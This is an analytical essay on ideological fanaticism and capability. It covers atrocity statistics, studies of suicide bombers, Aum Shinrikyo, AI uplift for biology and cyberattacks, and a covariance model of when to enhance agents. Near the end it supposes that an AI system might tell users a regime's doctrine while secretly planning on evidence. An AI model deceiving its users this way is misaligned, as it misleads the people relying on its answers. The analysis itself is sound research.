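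The formula shows whether harm rises or falls more reliably than it shows by how much. RAND considers threat the hardest of the three quantities to estimate because it depends on attackers' motives and plans. *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 works on terrorism risk, points out that simply multiplying the quantities ignores what defenders do, and that the probability used is often an analyst's best guess. Attackers also adapt, for example by choosing a method because nobody expects it. Police may respond by watching a capable fanatic more closely than a clumsy one, which reduces the advantage his skill gives him.

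### What the three traits add

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* identifies three traits of a fanatic: dogmatic certainty, "Manichean tribalism" (dividing humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them") and unconstrained violence. The certainty usually rests on an authority that followers believe is never wrong, such as a scripture, a party or a leader. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s, had a slogan that their organisation could not make mistakes. Unconstrained violence follows easily, since someone who expects victory to bring paradise can justify almost any means of winning.

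All three traits make an attempt more likely, and two of them also affect the other factors. Tribalism increases the scale of the harm, because the fanatic's list of enemies tends to grow. Stalin had Trotskyists executed even though they were communists, and the Islamic State killed Muslims it considered insufficiently pious. A readiness for violence can raise the chance of success, because someone willing to murder has more plans to choose from. According to the essay, most fanatics who came to power, including Lenin and Mao, did so by coup or revolution, which more scrupulous rivals might not have tried. Ruthlessness isn't always an advantage, because it also makes enemies. Dogmatism can lead to bad decisions, a handicap the next section covers.

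The essay uses a hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi" to show what certainty contributes. He has the hatred and the readiness to kill but remains open to changing his mind. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes's rule, the standard way of revising a probability given new evidence. If the expulsion organiser is 90% sure that the minority poisoned the wells, and a chemist's test gives a result that is 20 times as likely if nobody poisoned them as if the minority did, his confidence should fall to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 20), or about 31%. If he had started at 100%, the 0.1 would be zero, and his confidence would stay at 100% after any such test.

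The Bayesian Nazi is safer than a dogmatic one only if his hatred depends on beliefs that evidence can correct and he sees that evidence in time. At 90% confidence, he may already be sure enough to act. Until he changes his mind, his respect for evidence makes him more effective at causing harm, because he also heeds practical information, such as reports of blocked roads.

The essay's claim that there is no motive for mass harm without Manichean hatred is too strong. The essay's own list of atrocities includes the Congo Free State, where the agents of King Leopold II of Belgium worked people to death mainly for profit. An order from a superior can also be a motive.

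### Deaths from mass violence since 1800

The essay's historical evidence consists of two counts. The first finds that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest cases of intentional mass killing since 1800, all but the Congo Free State and the First World War. Ten cases is a small sample, but by the essay's figures they account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths in the 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people.

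The second count covers events that killed more than 500,000 people each, 253 million in total. It attributes 174 million of those deaths (69%) to fanatical actors and 40 million (16%) to non-fanatical ones. By type of government, totalitarian regimes account for 60% of the deaths, other authoritarian regimes for 30% and democracies for less than 3%.

Totalitarian regimes carried out almost 80% of the killing that the essay attributes to fanatics, and this overlap between the two ways of sorting is the most informative evidence about capability. A totalitarian state gives a fanatic soldiers, prisons, railways and many people who will follow orders. By the essay's very rough estimate, based mainly on surveys about support for violence, between 500 million and a billion people alive today could count as fanatics. Almost none of them will ever kill anyone, presumably in part because they lack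 the means, though some must also have overstated their support for violence to the interviewer.

Hitler, Lenin and Mao held their views years before they ruled anything, and then built governments that could act on those views, so fanaticism and state power were not separate causes of the harm they did.

Several coding choices affect the totals:

- The essay counts only intentional killing, because it wants to know what people with power choose to do. It therefore leaves out the famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, and the one that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million. It includes the famine in Ukraine under Stalin, on the ground that he made it worse deliberately.
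- It splits the Second World War into three entries. Even with the war as a single entry, though, that war, Stalin's and Mao's rule and the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China together killed more than 100 million people.
- It doesn't adjust for the size of the world's population. If it did, the Napoleonic Wars would probably enter the list, and fanaticism would be a major driver of seven of the ten instead of eight.
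- For three atrocities with poor records, it includes deaths from disease and hunger. It estimates that direct violence caused only about half of the deaths in two of them, the Taiping Rebellion and the Dungan Revolt.

Whether to count famines matters most, but it doesn't overturn the result. Adding the British Indian famines and the Great Leap Forward would lower the fanatics' share from 69% to about 66% if Mao's famine counts as fanatical, and to about 56% if it doesn't. Estimates of the death toll also vary widely. Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, puts deaths in mass killings since 1900 at between 80 and 200 million.

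One reader objected that selecting intentional killings and then finding fanatics behind them is circular. A co-author replied that people can kill deliberately for land, money or strategic advantage, as Leopold's agents did. That answers the objection well. A more serious problem is that the same people defined fanaticism and judged which atrocities it drove, and they acknowledge that they are not historians.

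In the essay's comments, an Indonesian sociologist cited the Indonesian massacres of 1965–66 as a case where an ideology of freedom and rational order coexisted with mass killing. Anti-communists killed between 500,000 and a million people, with American encouragement. The co-author agreed that the United States shared the blame, but attributed the massacres largely to fanatical anti-communism. This may be correct, but if a liberal government's crimes count as fanatical whenever its officials believed strongly enough in their cause, few mass killings with a stated cause will fall outside the category.

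Both counts also start from atrocities, so they can show that fanatics did much of the killing but not how dangerous a fanatic with power usually is. Measuring that would also require counting the fanatical movements that gained power and killed few people.

### Fanaticism or unequal power

Another commenter proposed that unequal power explains atrocities better than fanaticism. The Mongols, on this view, wanted an empire and had an extremely effective way of fighting, but didn't consider their enemies evil. European colonisers had far better weapons than the peoples they conquered, and would have taken the land for material reasons even without an ideology. Abolishing fanaticism, the commenter argued, could have stopped Hitler but not Genghis Khan.

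The co-author answered that such a wand would still have prevented or reduced eight of the ten worst atrocities in recent history. He also cited historians who think Genghis Khan came to believe that heaven had given him a right to rule the world. The commenter found this weak evidence, because the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions.

The co-author then argued that inequality can make the world safer, because war between equals is long and costly, whereas a much weaker side gives in or loses quickly. He pointed out that wars between states and mass atrocities were unusually rare between about 1990 and 2015, when the United States was far stronger than any rival. A large imbalance may prevent battles, but it doesn't protect the weaker side from someone who wants them dead. The same period includes the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which soldiers and militias killed hundreds of thousands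 of people who had almost no means of defending themselves. American dominance over other states did not reduce the inequality between the killers and their victims.

The two explanations mostly concern different factors in the formula. Unequal power raises the chance of success and the scale of the harm, while fanaticism raises the chance of an attempt. In 1920, Hitler already had the hatred but did not yet control a state. The co-author makes a similar point when he writes that the values of whoever holds the power matter most.

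In *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, Eswaran (2021) models groups that commit atrocities to gain territory, with a sense of "us" and "them" adding to that motive. Using data from 1800 to 2020, Eswaran finds that religion, ethnicity and political ideology are all associated with mass atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. These associations don't prove that the identities caused the killing, since leaders who want land may stir up hatred to get it.

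The commenter is right that fanaticism is only one of the things that can lead a powerful group to attempt an atrocity, which broadens the fanatic objection. Extra capability is also dangerous in a conqueror who hates nobody but considers the people in his way worthless. The commenter concluded that people should spread power out instead of trusting anyone to stay benevolent, which bears on the later question of when to favour capable agents.

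### What skill adds to an attack

Studies of terrorists isolate the effect of a fanatic's skill better than atrocity totals do, because researchers can compare people who share a cause and an organisation but differ in ability. Atrocity totals also depend on the power of the state the fanatic controls, and we can't separate that from his skill.

Benmelech and Berrebi (2007), in *Human Capital and the Productivity of Suicide Bombers*, used Israeli security records on 148 Palestinian suicide bombers who carried out 135 attacks between September 2000 and August 2005. They took age and education as signs of ability. Of the bombers, 18% had gone beyond high school, compared with 8% of Palestinians in general.

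Ability made the most difference to whether an attack failed. In the sample, 42 bombers gave up, panicked, failed to set off their bombs or aroused suspicion and were stopped. Their average age was 18.8, compared with 22.0 for the others. The study's percentages imply that about one in nine of the educated bombers failed in this way, compared with about one in three of the rest. The pattern remained when Benmelech and Berrebi allowed for the type of target, but they could not rule out that organisations gave older and more educated people easier missions.

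Organisations also seem to have matched attackers to targets. A 25-year-old was 28 percentage points more likely than an 18-year-old to attack in a city of more than 50,000 people. Attacks in these cities killed 6.2 people on average, compared with 1.4 elsewhere.

The effect of education on the number of deaths is smaller than the study's text suggests. Benmelech and Berrebi write that an educated bomber killed roughly four to six more people in a large city than an uneducated one. Those figures are only the extra effect of education in large cities compared with small ones. In small cities, educated bombers killed fewer people than uneducated ones, by 2.34 in the full sample and 4.68 among those who reached their targets. The difference in a large city is the sum of the two effects:

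All bombers: 3.99 − 2.34 = 1.65

Those who reached their targets: 5.83 − 4.68 = 1.15

So education was associated with one or two more deaths per attack in a large city. The average attack in the sample killed 3.7 people.

The same records suggest how much resolve can matter. Suicide attacks made up 0.6% of about 25,000 Palestinian attacks in those years but caused about half of the deaths. Each suicide attack killed 3.4 people on average, while other attacks killed roughly one person for every fifty attacks. Weapons and targets must explain much of this gap, since the 25,000 presumably include many minor incidents. But an attacker who doesn't need to escape can carry out plans that nobody else would consider, so resolve affects which attacks are possible as well as the chance that someone attempts one.

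Leaders of such organisations appear to value skill too. *The Quality of Terror* (Bueno De Mesquita, 2005) presents a mathematical model in which people with little ability or education are the most likely to volunteer, perhaps because they have less to give up. The organisation then screens the volunteers and takes the best. If five of 100 volunteers were educated and the organisation accepted 20 people, including four of those five, educated people would be 5% of the volunteers but 20% of the members.

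The model explains how terrorists can be better educated than their neighbours even though a bad economy produces more terrorism. It also means that bombers' high level of education is no evidence that education makes people fanatical. The model is theoretical, but recruiters would have little reason to turn away willing volunteers if ability made no difference.

Resources make a group deadlier by letting it attack more often. Clauset and Gleditsch (2012), in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, studied attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2008 and found that groups attack more often as they gain members and experience. Attacks help a group grow, and growth leads to more attacks. But the number of deaths in an attack was unrelated to the group's size or experience, and a small group's attack was as likely to be very deadly as a large group's. If a small group carries out two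 attacks a year and a large one carries out twenty, and each attack kills three people on average, the small group kills six people a year and the large one kills 60.

For terrorist groups, then, resources mostly increase the number of attempts, and we can't simply match each kind of capability to one factor. This doesn't contradict Benmelech and Berrebi, who compared individual attackers within one campaign, because a large group can still have few able members.

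The essay *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* argues that terrorist groups are generally ineffective and sabotage their own aims because their members mainly want company and status. If so, more skill would add less harm than the formula predicts, since members would use some of it to impress one another. But if members gain status through attacks, they still have a reason to make those attacks deadly.

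### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara, the leader of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, convinced his followers that an apocalyptic war was coming. The cult had plenty of money, and its members included graduates in chemistry, biology and medicine. In March 1995 they released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. A group with the same beliefs but no chemists could hardly have carried out the attack.

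The cult had hoped to kill far more people. It had also spent years trying to develop biological weapons, but its attempts to use them caused no known deaths. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews with imprisoned members, found that the scientists' degrees had not given them the practical experience they needed. The cult's strict hierarchy let Asahara start and fund a weapons programme without persuading anyone, but obedience to him also distorted his followers' judgement of how the work was going. The cult carried on despite repeated accidents.

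The formula explains both the attack and the failures. Asahara's followers were almost certain to keep trying, and they wanted to do enormous harm, but their chance of success in biology was close to zero, so the expected harm was too. Such a group also has the most to gain from help with the one thing it lacks. Raising its chance of success from 1% to 10% would multiply the expected harm by ten, while giving the same help to people with no wish to kill would add none.

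### What AI gives people with bad aims

Most fanatics who killed on a large scale have needed the power of a state. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* predicts that advanced AI could change this, because one person or a small group controlling a superintelligent system might do as much harm as a government. The evidence from existing models concerns much smaller gains in capability.

Hong and colleagues (February 2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices to test whether AI models give beginners laboratory skills. Help from models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks in the laboratory. This fits the experience of Aum Shinrikyo, whose scientists could read the literature but often couldn't make things work in practice.

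The result is reassuring about complete beginners using those models, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If it had two equal groups and a fifth of the people without AI finished the tasks, about two fifths of those with AI would have had to finish for the trial to detect the difference reliably. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. A determined group might not rely on novices, and someone with a chemistry degree who is stuck on one problem may get more from a good adviser than someone who has never worked in a laboratory would.

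Attackers also use AI to break into computers. They can combine automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. This makes familiar kinds of attack faster and cheaper.

In the formula, cheaper attacks increase the number of attempts. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a gang that goes from 100 attempts a month to 1,000 will succeed ten times a month instead of once, even though each attack is no more likely to succeed. Thieves gain from this as much as fanatics do.

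Automation also makes it easier to persist. Human attackers eventually get tired or lose interest, so a campaign that takes months has usually required rare dedication. Software can keep trying for as long as someone pays to run it, so a person with only a mild grudge can be as persistent as a zealot.

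## Whether capable people tend to have better goals

Capability would be less dangerous if capable people were usually decent. The correlation claim is that we can't count on this. It would be false if ability improved people's goals, for example by helping them see through propaganda, or if bad goals made people less able, for example because fanatics drive away honest advisers.

### Aaronson and the German scientists

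Aaronson thinks education improves people morally. He compares a brilliant mind that cares only about paperclips to people with extraordinary intellects who care mostly about heroin. Both can exist, but he thinks great ability rarely occurs with such bad goals unless something causes the mismatch. He believes at most in the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" rather than orthogonality.

The joke has an exact meaning in statistics. If two traits are drawn as arrows, their correlation is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. The correlation is zero at 90 degrees, 0.17 at 80 degrees and 0.5 at 60 degrees. A pretty large angle would therefore mean a weak tendency for more capable people to have better goals.

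Aaronson's main evidence is the Second World War. He describes most Nazis with doctorates and professorships as "mediocrities" who resented better colleagues, such as Max Planck and David Hilbert, who found Hitler's ideology contemptible. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions. The Allies had Alan Turing, John von Neumann, Enrico Fermi and many others. Aaronson thinks they won partly because the more moral side attracted the more thoughtful people.

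He leaves out Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics and both supported Hitler from the 1920s. It is also easy to call a professor second-rate once we know he was a Nazi. A fairer test would rank scientists by their work before 1933, then count the party members at each rank. Many of the leading scientists who left were Jewish or had Jewish spouses, so they had reason to oppose Hitler whatever their ability. Planck and Hilbert, who were not Jewish, are better evidence for Aaronson's view.

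The outcome of the war is weaker evidence, because it is a single case and the winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union. The atomic bomb, the refugee scientists' most famous contribution, wasn't ready until after Germany had surrendered.

Dung doesn't dispute that intelligence may have helped the German scientists recognise what was wrong with Nazism. But he thinks an agent can recognise what is right without wanting to do it, so an AI that understood ethics could still keep a bad final goal.

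People do seem to change their goals after reflection, and Dung suggests two possible explanations for this apparent difference from such an AI. The first is that people's real final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. On this view, a physicist who fled Germany and an official who stayed to plan deportations had the same final goals. This makes the theory consistent with how people behave, but the term "final goal" then no longer describes what made the official dangerous. The second is that intelligence and goals may be connected in people but not in AI systems, whose goals may come from a training process that is independent of their reasoning. If so, Aaronson could be right about scientists, but we could learn little about machines from his evidence.

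### Educated perpetrators

On 20 January 1942, fifteen senior German officials met at Wannsee, in Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Jasch and Kreutzmüller report in *The Participants* that ten of them had been to university and eight held doctorates. They add that a doctorate in law or philosophy was much easier to get in the 1920s than it is today.

These figures show that education doesn't stop people from organising genocide, but not that it makes them more likely to, because German ministries hired many lawyers whatever their politics. If half of all senior officials had doctorates, we would expect seven or eight in any group of fifteen to have one. A better comparison would be with officials of similar rank and schooling who resigned or refused to take part.

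Some of the men fit Aaronson's picture of resentful failures. Reinhard Heydrich, who called the meeting, was one of several who joined the SS after failing to start careers elsewhere and became radical only once they were in it. Others joined the Nazi Party out of opportunism after it had consolidated its power. An opportunist doesn't have to hate anyone to plan deportations well, and a law degree may get him the job. Fanatics who run a state can put able people to murderous work whatever goals those people started with.

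Three of the participants had studied at the University of Jena, where nationalist ideas flourished in the 1920s and which later became a model Nazi university with a race researcher as its rector. Jasch and Kreutzmüller also note that many of the fifteen first turned to radical politics in student fraternities or paramilitary groups. A university can improve its students' legal skills while making their values worse. So the abolition of slavery, which Aaronson credits to education, may have resulted from liberal teaching rather than greater ability.

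### Schooling and support for violence

After the attacks of September 2001, several prominent American politicians called for more aid and education to end terrorism. Krueger and Malečková's *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (2003) found little reason to expect this to work.

Part of their evidence is a poll of 1,357 Palestinian adults in December 2001. Among people who couldn't read, 72% supported armed attacks on Israeli targets, compared with 86% of those with a secondary education. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 46 percentage points in the first group and 74 in the second. The margin was 68 points among people with more than a secondary education, so support didn't keep rising with schooling.

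The same poll asked whether any circumstances could justify terrorism for political goals. Of people who couldn't read, 32% said yes and 22% had no opinion, compared with 39% and 9% of those with a secondary education. Among people who gave an opinion, 42% of the first group and 43% of the second said yes. Schooling was therefore barely related to whether people accepted terrorism in principle, although more educated people were still more likely to support attacks on Israel.

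The respondents were living through one of the worst periods of the conflict, and "Israeli targets" included soldiers as well as civilians. Krueger and Malečková warn that the results are highly specific to this setting. The poll doesn't measure how good anyone's values were, but its results count against the idea that schooling reliably turns people against political violence.

Krueger and Malečková also compared 129 dead fighters from Hezbollah, a Lebanese militant movement, with about 120,000 Lebanese people of similar age. Of the 78 fighters whose education they knew, 47% had attended secondary school or gone further, compared with 38% of the population. In one of their estimates, a 30-percentage-point increase in the share of people with secondary schooling was associated with an 8% rise in participation in Hezbollah. The association was no longer statistically significant once they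 accounted for where people lived. Even a firm result would be hard to interpret, because militant groups often pick the most educated volunteers.

They found no sign that education reduces organised hatred in richer countries either. In 1997, about a tenth of American counties had a hate group such as the Ku Klux Klan, and counties with more high school graduates were more likely to have one. In Germany in the early 1990s, a county's average level of education was unrelated to the amount of violence against foreigners there. But these figures are for whole counties, so the people who joined the groups or attacked foreigners could still have been the least educated residents.

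The evidence about individual extremists is clearer. In *Engineers of jihad*, Gambetta and Hertog found that people with a background in engineering were overrepresented among Islamist radicals. Their earlier count covered 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. At least 196 of them, or 49%, had some higher education, at a time when about 12% of young people in Arab countries entered it. Of the 178 whose subject they could identify, 44% had studied engineering, compared with about 18% of male students in the same countries.

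Engineering is among the hardest degrees to get into in most of these countries, so its students are able. In an interview with Good Authority, a website about politics, Gambetta and Hertog rejected the explanation that militant groups recruit engineers to build bombs, since engineers in these groups were no more likely than other graduates to do technical work. They attribute the overrepresentation of engineers among extremists to thwarted ambition in weak economies. Engineers were not overrepresented among extremists in Saudi Arabia, where they could find good jobs. Gambetta and Hertog also cite surveys in which engineering graduates had, on average, a stronger preference for order and certainty.

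On the far left, by contrast, engineers were almost absent and students of the humanities and social sciences were common. A person's subject seems to help predict which kind of extremism might attract them, but no subject protected its students from all kinds. Only a tiny fraction of engineers become militants, so an engineering degree is not a useful warning sign.

### Intelligence and generosity

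Schooling is a crude measure of ability, since it also depends on money and on what schools teach. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2023) used a better measure, the intelligence scores from Sweden's military service tests, which nearly all young men took. It matched the scores of more than 1.2 million men with later records of donations to charity, voting in the 2009 European election and ownership of environmentally friendly cars.

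The table shows how much more likely a man was to do each of these things if his score was one standard deviation (about 15 IQ points) higher. The last column compares the brothers in 5,890 pairs of twins.

| Behaviour | All men | Twin brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 41% | 26% |
| Voting | 30% | 11% |
| Having an eco-friendly car | 14% | 13% |

Twins usually share a home, a school and many friends, so the smaller numbers in the last column suggest that family background explains part of the raw link. Elinder and Erixson also allowed for personality, and found that income, education and family situation explained little of the remaining link. This is good evidence of a connection, but non-identical twins differ in their genes, and one brother may have had an illness or a good teacher that the other didn't.

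The differences are smaller than the percentages suggest. About 17% of the men had a recorded donation, so a 41% increase means about 24 donors per hundred men instead of 17. In a survey of 581 men, those who scored one standard deviation higher in ability reported, on average, only 0.15 standard deviations more altruism. Treated as a correlation, 0.15 corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees, which fits Aaronson's phrase rather well.

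These are also measures of ordinary good citizenship in a peaceful democracy. Voting counts as generous regardless of the party chosen, so someone who votes for a party that wants to expel people scores as well as any other voter. Someone who gives to the needy every month might still sign a deportation order if his government asked him to.

Experiments with money give less consistent results. Elinder and Erixson list studies in which more intelligent people gave more, others in which they gave less and a few that found no relationship. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains in any one round by betraying the other, but both do better over time if they cooperate. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* cites a meta-analysis in which students cooperated 5% to 8% more for every extra 100 points in their college's average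 score on the SAT, an American admissions test. But clever players may simply be better at seeing their own advantage, and people with harmful goals, such as two organisers of an expulsion, could cooperate for the same reason.

Ability may do more to direct generosity than to increase it. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (2026) found that people who did better on most measures of reasoning tended to favour altruism that was fair and effective. Reasoning was often less strongly linked to how generous people said they were in daily life, and some of those links were negative.

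### Dark traits

Psychologists group three traits as the "dark triad": psychopathy (a lack of empathy and remorse), Machiavellianism (cold manipulation) and narcissism (a sense of superiority and a wish to dominate). *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle et al., 2013) combined 48 samples and found no consistent relationship between any of these traits and intelligence. This contradicts both the idea that highly intelligent people are more prone to these traits and the idea that less intelligent people become manipulative to compensate.

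Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, reached nearly the same conclusion from 143 studies. The only exception was a small negative link between intelligence and the impulsive, antisocial side of psychopathy. Of the 222 results, 192 concerned psychopathy and only 15 each concerned manipulation and narcissism, so the evidence on those two traits is limited.

According to Clearer Thinking, a website that runs psychological studies, the correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.03 in the first meta-analysis and from −0.06 to 0.08 in the second. In its own sample of 701 people, IQ correlated more strongly with narcissism (−0.20) and sadism (−0.24). But even the correlation with sadism means that IQ accounts for only about 6% of the differences in that trait, and one sample is much weaker evidence than dozens of others.

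None of these studies measured fanaticism. A fanatic who would die for his cause may score low on selfishness and give generously to his comrades. We therefore have to guess how strongly ability is related to the goals that matter most here.

Suppose ability and the goodness of people's goals both follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is 0.15, as with self-reported altruism in Sweden. Call goals terrible if they are more than two standard deviations below average. About 2.2% of people with average ability would have terrible goals, compared with 1.0% of people whose ability is two standard deviations above average. But if each of the abler people could do ten times as much harm, the expected harm per person from terrible goals would be more than four times as high in the abler group.

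### What dogmatism costs

Aaronson explains the Allies' competence by their goals, rather than the other way round, when he remarks that they attracted better scientists. The argument applies best to dogmatic goals, because people who aren't allowed to question a doctrine can't correct the mistakes that follow from it.

In the 1930s, Lenard and Stark campaigned against relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". The Nazi government had already dismissed Jewish professors in 1933, and many of those who fled later worked for the Allies. Germany's nuclear programme never produced a working reactor. Hostility to modern physics was at most part of the reason, since the programme also had far less money than the American one.

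Fanatics have also lost food and soldiers because of their dogmatism. During China's Great Leap Forward, officials who doubted Mao's farming policies risked punishment, so many of them reported enormous harvests that didn't exist, while people starved. The Islamic State wasted resources holding Dabiq, a Syrian town with little military value, because a prophecy placed the final battle there.

Fanatics find it hard to keep allies too, because they tend to see rival fanatics as enemies and moderates as corrupt. Hitler and Stalin cooperated for less than two years before Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Liberal states can more easily work with partners whose beliefs they dislike, as they did when they allied with Stalin after the invasion.

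Suppose the expulsion organiser has 80 drivers, dismisses 20 because they belong to the minority, and refuses to borrow lorries from a neighbouring province because he despises its religion. The vaccination organiser starts with the same staff, keeps all her drivers and accepts the loan. She is now more capable than he is, but gaining skill did not make either of them a better person. If capability and good goals are correlated for this reason, the correlation gives us no reason to think that more training would improve his goals.

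### How fanatics limit the costs

Fanatics can often confine their dogmatism to subjects where mistakes don't threaten their power. In 1937 the SS newspaper attacked Heisenberg as a "white Jew" because he defended modern physics. Two years later the army recruited him to work on uranium. Nazi engineers also built the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, and Soviet scientists built nuclear weapons under Stalin. Hitler, Stalin and Mao held wild beliefs about their enemies but were very good at propaganda and at outmanoeuvring rivals.

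A regime that can't invent something may be able to steal it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, gave the Soviet Union details of the American atomic bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed its design. Open societies attract talented foreigners but also give some of them access to secrets. An AI model would be easier to copy than a bomb, because its abilities are stored as a file of numbers that a thief could run on other computers.

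Fanatics can also use methods that other people rule out. The Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned such weapons, and Iran sent children into human-wave attacks during its war with Iraq. A threat of nuclear war is more credible from a leader who seems willing to die for his cause. But cruelty doesn't always bring an advantage. German and Japanese doctors killed prisoners in medical experiments during the Second World War, and the experiments brought neither country much military benefit.

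These escapes weaken the correlation between bad goals and incompetence, most of all in weapons, policing and propaganda. A fanatical state may have poor farms and excellent missiles, so anyone who judges it by its general backwardness may underestimate how much harm it could do.

### Whether open societies win in time

The damage from dogmatism builds up slowly. Germany drove out its Jewish scientists in 1933, but by 1942 it controlled most of Europe. The Khmer Rouge ruined Cambodia's economy and lost power in less than four years, but by then they had caused the deaths of more than a million people.

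Fanatical states can also spend a larger share of their income on weapons. North Korea probably spends about a quarter of its national income on its armed forces, while many European countries have spent less than 2%. Suppose a fanatical country and an open one start with economies of equal size. The fanatical one spends 25% of its income on weapons and grows by 1% a year, while the open one spends 2% and grows by 3%. At those rates, the open country's military budget would take about 129 years to catch up.

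An open country can change its habits much faster than that, as the United States did after 1940. Its larger economy then becomes a great advantage, if it notices the danger and survives the first attack. But its voters may not want to pay for weapons until the danger is obvious, and the United States didn't enter the war until Japan attacked it.

People also tend to leave fanatical states for freer ones if they can, which shifts talent towards open societies. A government can stop this by closing its borders, as North Korea has done. Closing them makes the country poorer, but poverty alone has seldom brought down the most oppressive regimes. Foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, while Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. The Soviet Union collapsed partly from economic exhaustion, but only more than seventy years after the revolution.

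Advanced AI could make the short period the only one that matters, because the first group to control a superintelligent system might be able to use it to stay in power permanently, even if an open society would otherwise have overtaken that group fifty years later. Dogmatism might still slow fanatics down before they gain that control, since a government that requires its AI systems to repeat its doctrine may get worse advice than one that wants accurate answers. But an AI system might also learn to repeat the doctrine to its users while relying on the evidence when it plans, much as the German army did when it hired Heisenberg.

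## When more capable agents should be favoured

Ability and good goals seem at best weakly linked in people, and a few people with terrible goals can do enormous harm. Anyone who funds a training course or releases an AI model therefore has to ask whether its benefits will outweigh the harm some recipients do with it. That depends on how good the recipients' goals are on average, and on whether those with better goals gain more from it.

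### The rule

In the crude model used earlier, an agent with capability *c* produces value *v* per unit of capability, or *cv* in total. Across a group of agents, the average benefit is

E[*cv*] = E[*c*]E[*v*] + Cov(*c*, *v*)

E means the average over the group. E[*c*]E[*v*] is the benefit the group would produce if capability had no connection with goals. The covariance, Cov(*c*, *v*), corrects for any connection. It is the amount by which each agent's capability exceeds the average times the amount by which its *v* exceeds the average, averaged over the group. It is positive if more capable agents tend to have better goals and negative if they tend to have worse ones.

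Suppose every agent has a capability of 1, and 95% of them do 1 unit of good while 5% do 30 units of harm. The average *v* is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 30 = −0.55. The covariance is zero because everyone is equally capable, so the average benefit is also −0.55. Doubling everyone's capability doubles the average loss to 1.10, even though 95% of the agents mean well.

A weak correlation between capability and *v* could nearly cancel this loss. Suppose capability still averages 1 but has a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard deviation of *v* is about 6.76, because a few agents are so harmful. If the correlation is 0.15, as it was between ability and self-reported altruism in Sweden, the covariance is 0.15 × 0.5 × 6.76 = 0.51, and the average benefit rises to −0.04. The harmful agents in this group are about a third less capable than the others.

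However, this correlation wouldn't justify giving everyone more capability. An equal increase of one unit for each agent would still change the average benefit by −0.55, because the harmful agents would gain as much as the others. A decision about whether to help should therefore depend on *d*, the extra capability that each agent would get from it:

change in average benefit = E[*d*]E[*v*] + Cov(*d*, *v*)

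This assumes the help doesn't change anyone's goals. If only the well-meaning 95% get the extra unit, the average benefit rises by 0.95. The average *v* in the group is as bad as before, but the covariance between *d* and *v* outweighs it.

### Screening

If screening cut the share of harmful agents from 5% to 1%, the average *v* would be 0.99 − 0.30 = +0.69, and doubling everyone's capability would double a gain. The break-even share is 1 in 31, because one harmful agent cancels the work of 30 others. It falls quickly as the possible harm grows:

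| Harm done by each harmful agent | Largest harmful share at which helping everyone pays |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% |
| 30 | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

Even a crude screen can be worthwhile. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a course that would give each of them one more unit of capability, and 50 of them are harmful. The extra capability leads to 1 unit of benefit if the person is well-meaning and 30 units of harm if the person is harmful. A screen that rejects 80% of the harmful applicants and wrongly rejects 20% of the others would admit 760 well-meaning people and 10 harmful ones, for a net benefit of 760 − 300 = 460. Admitting everyone would give 950 − 1,500 = −550.

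If each harmful person did only 5 units of harm, admitting everyone would give 700 and screening would give 710, and the gain of 10 might not justify running the screen. Careful screening therefore makes sense before teaching people to grow dangerous viruses, but not before teaching them first aid.

Applicants can also prepare for screening. Someone who wants to expel a minority can learn to give humane answers in an interview, so a better test is how he treated people when kindness was against his own interests. But he may never have had the chance to show what he would do with real power.

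### Defence

The example so far assumes that nobody stops the harmful agents. If the well-meaning majority prevents a share *b* of the harm, the average benefit becomes

*c* × (0.95 − 1.5 × (1 − *b*))

This is positive when *b* is above 37%. If defenders prevent half the harm and everyone's capability is 1, the average benefit is +0.20. Doubling everyone's capability can then make things better or worse, depending on what it does to *b*:

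| Share of harm prevented after doubling | Average benefit |
|---|---|
| 30% | −0.20 |
| 50% | +0.40 |
| 70% | +1.00 |

A tool that finds flaws in software might raise *b* if defenders get it first and repair their systems promptly, or lower it if attackers need only one unrepaired machine. The number of well-meaning people matters less here than whether they can use the new capability to stop attackers.

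### The dispute over enhancement

Harris disagrees with Persson and Savulescu about cognitive enhancement, which means improving people's thinking, for example with drugs, implants or genetic changes. Harris counts on it to provide better defences. Persson and Savulescu fear that it would help dangerous people do harm, and they want research into moral bioenhancement, which means strengthening altruism and the sense of justice by biological methods.

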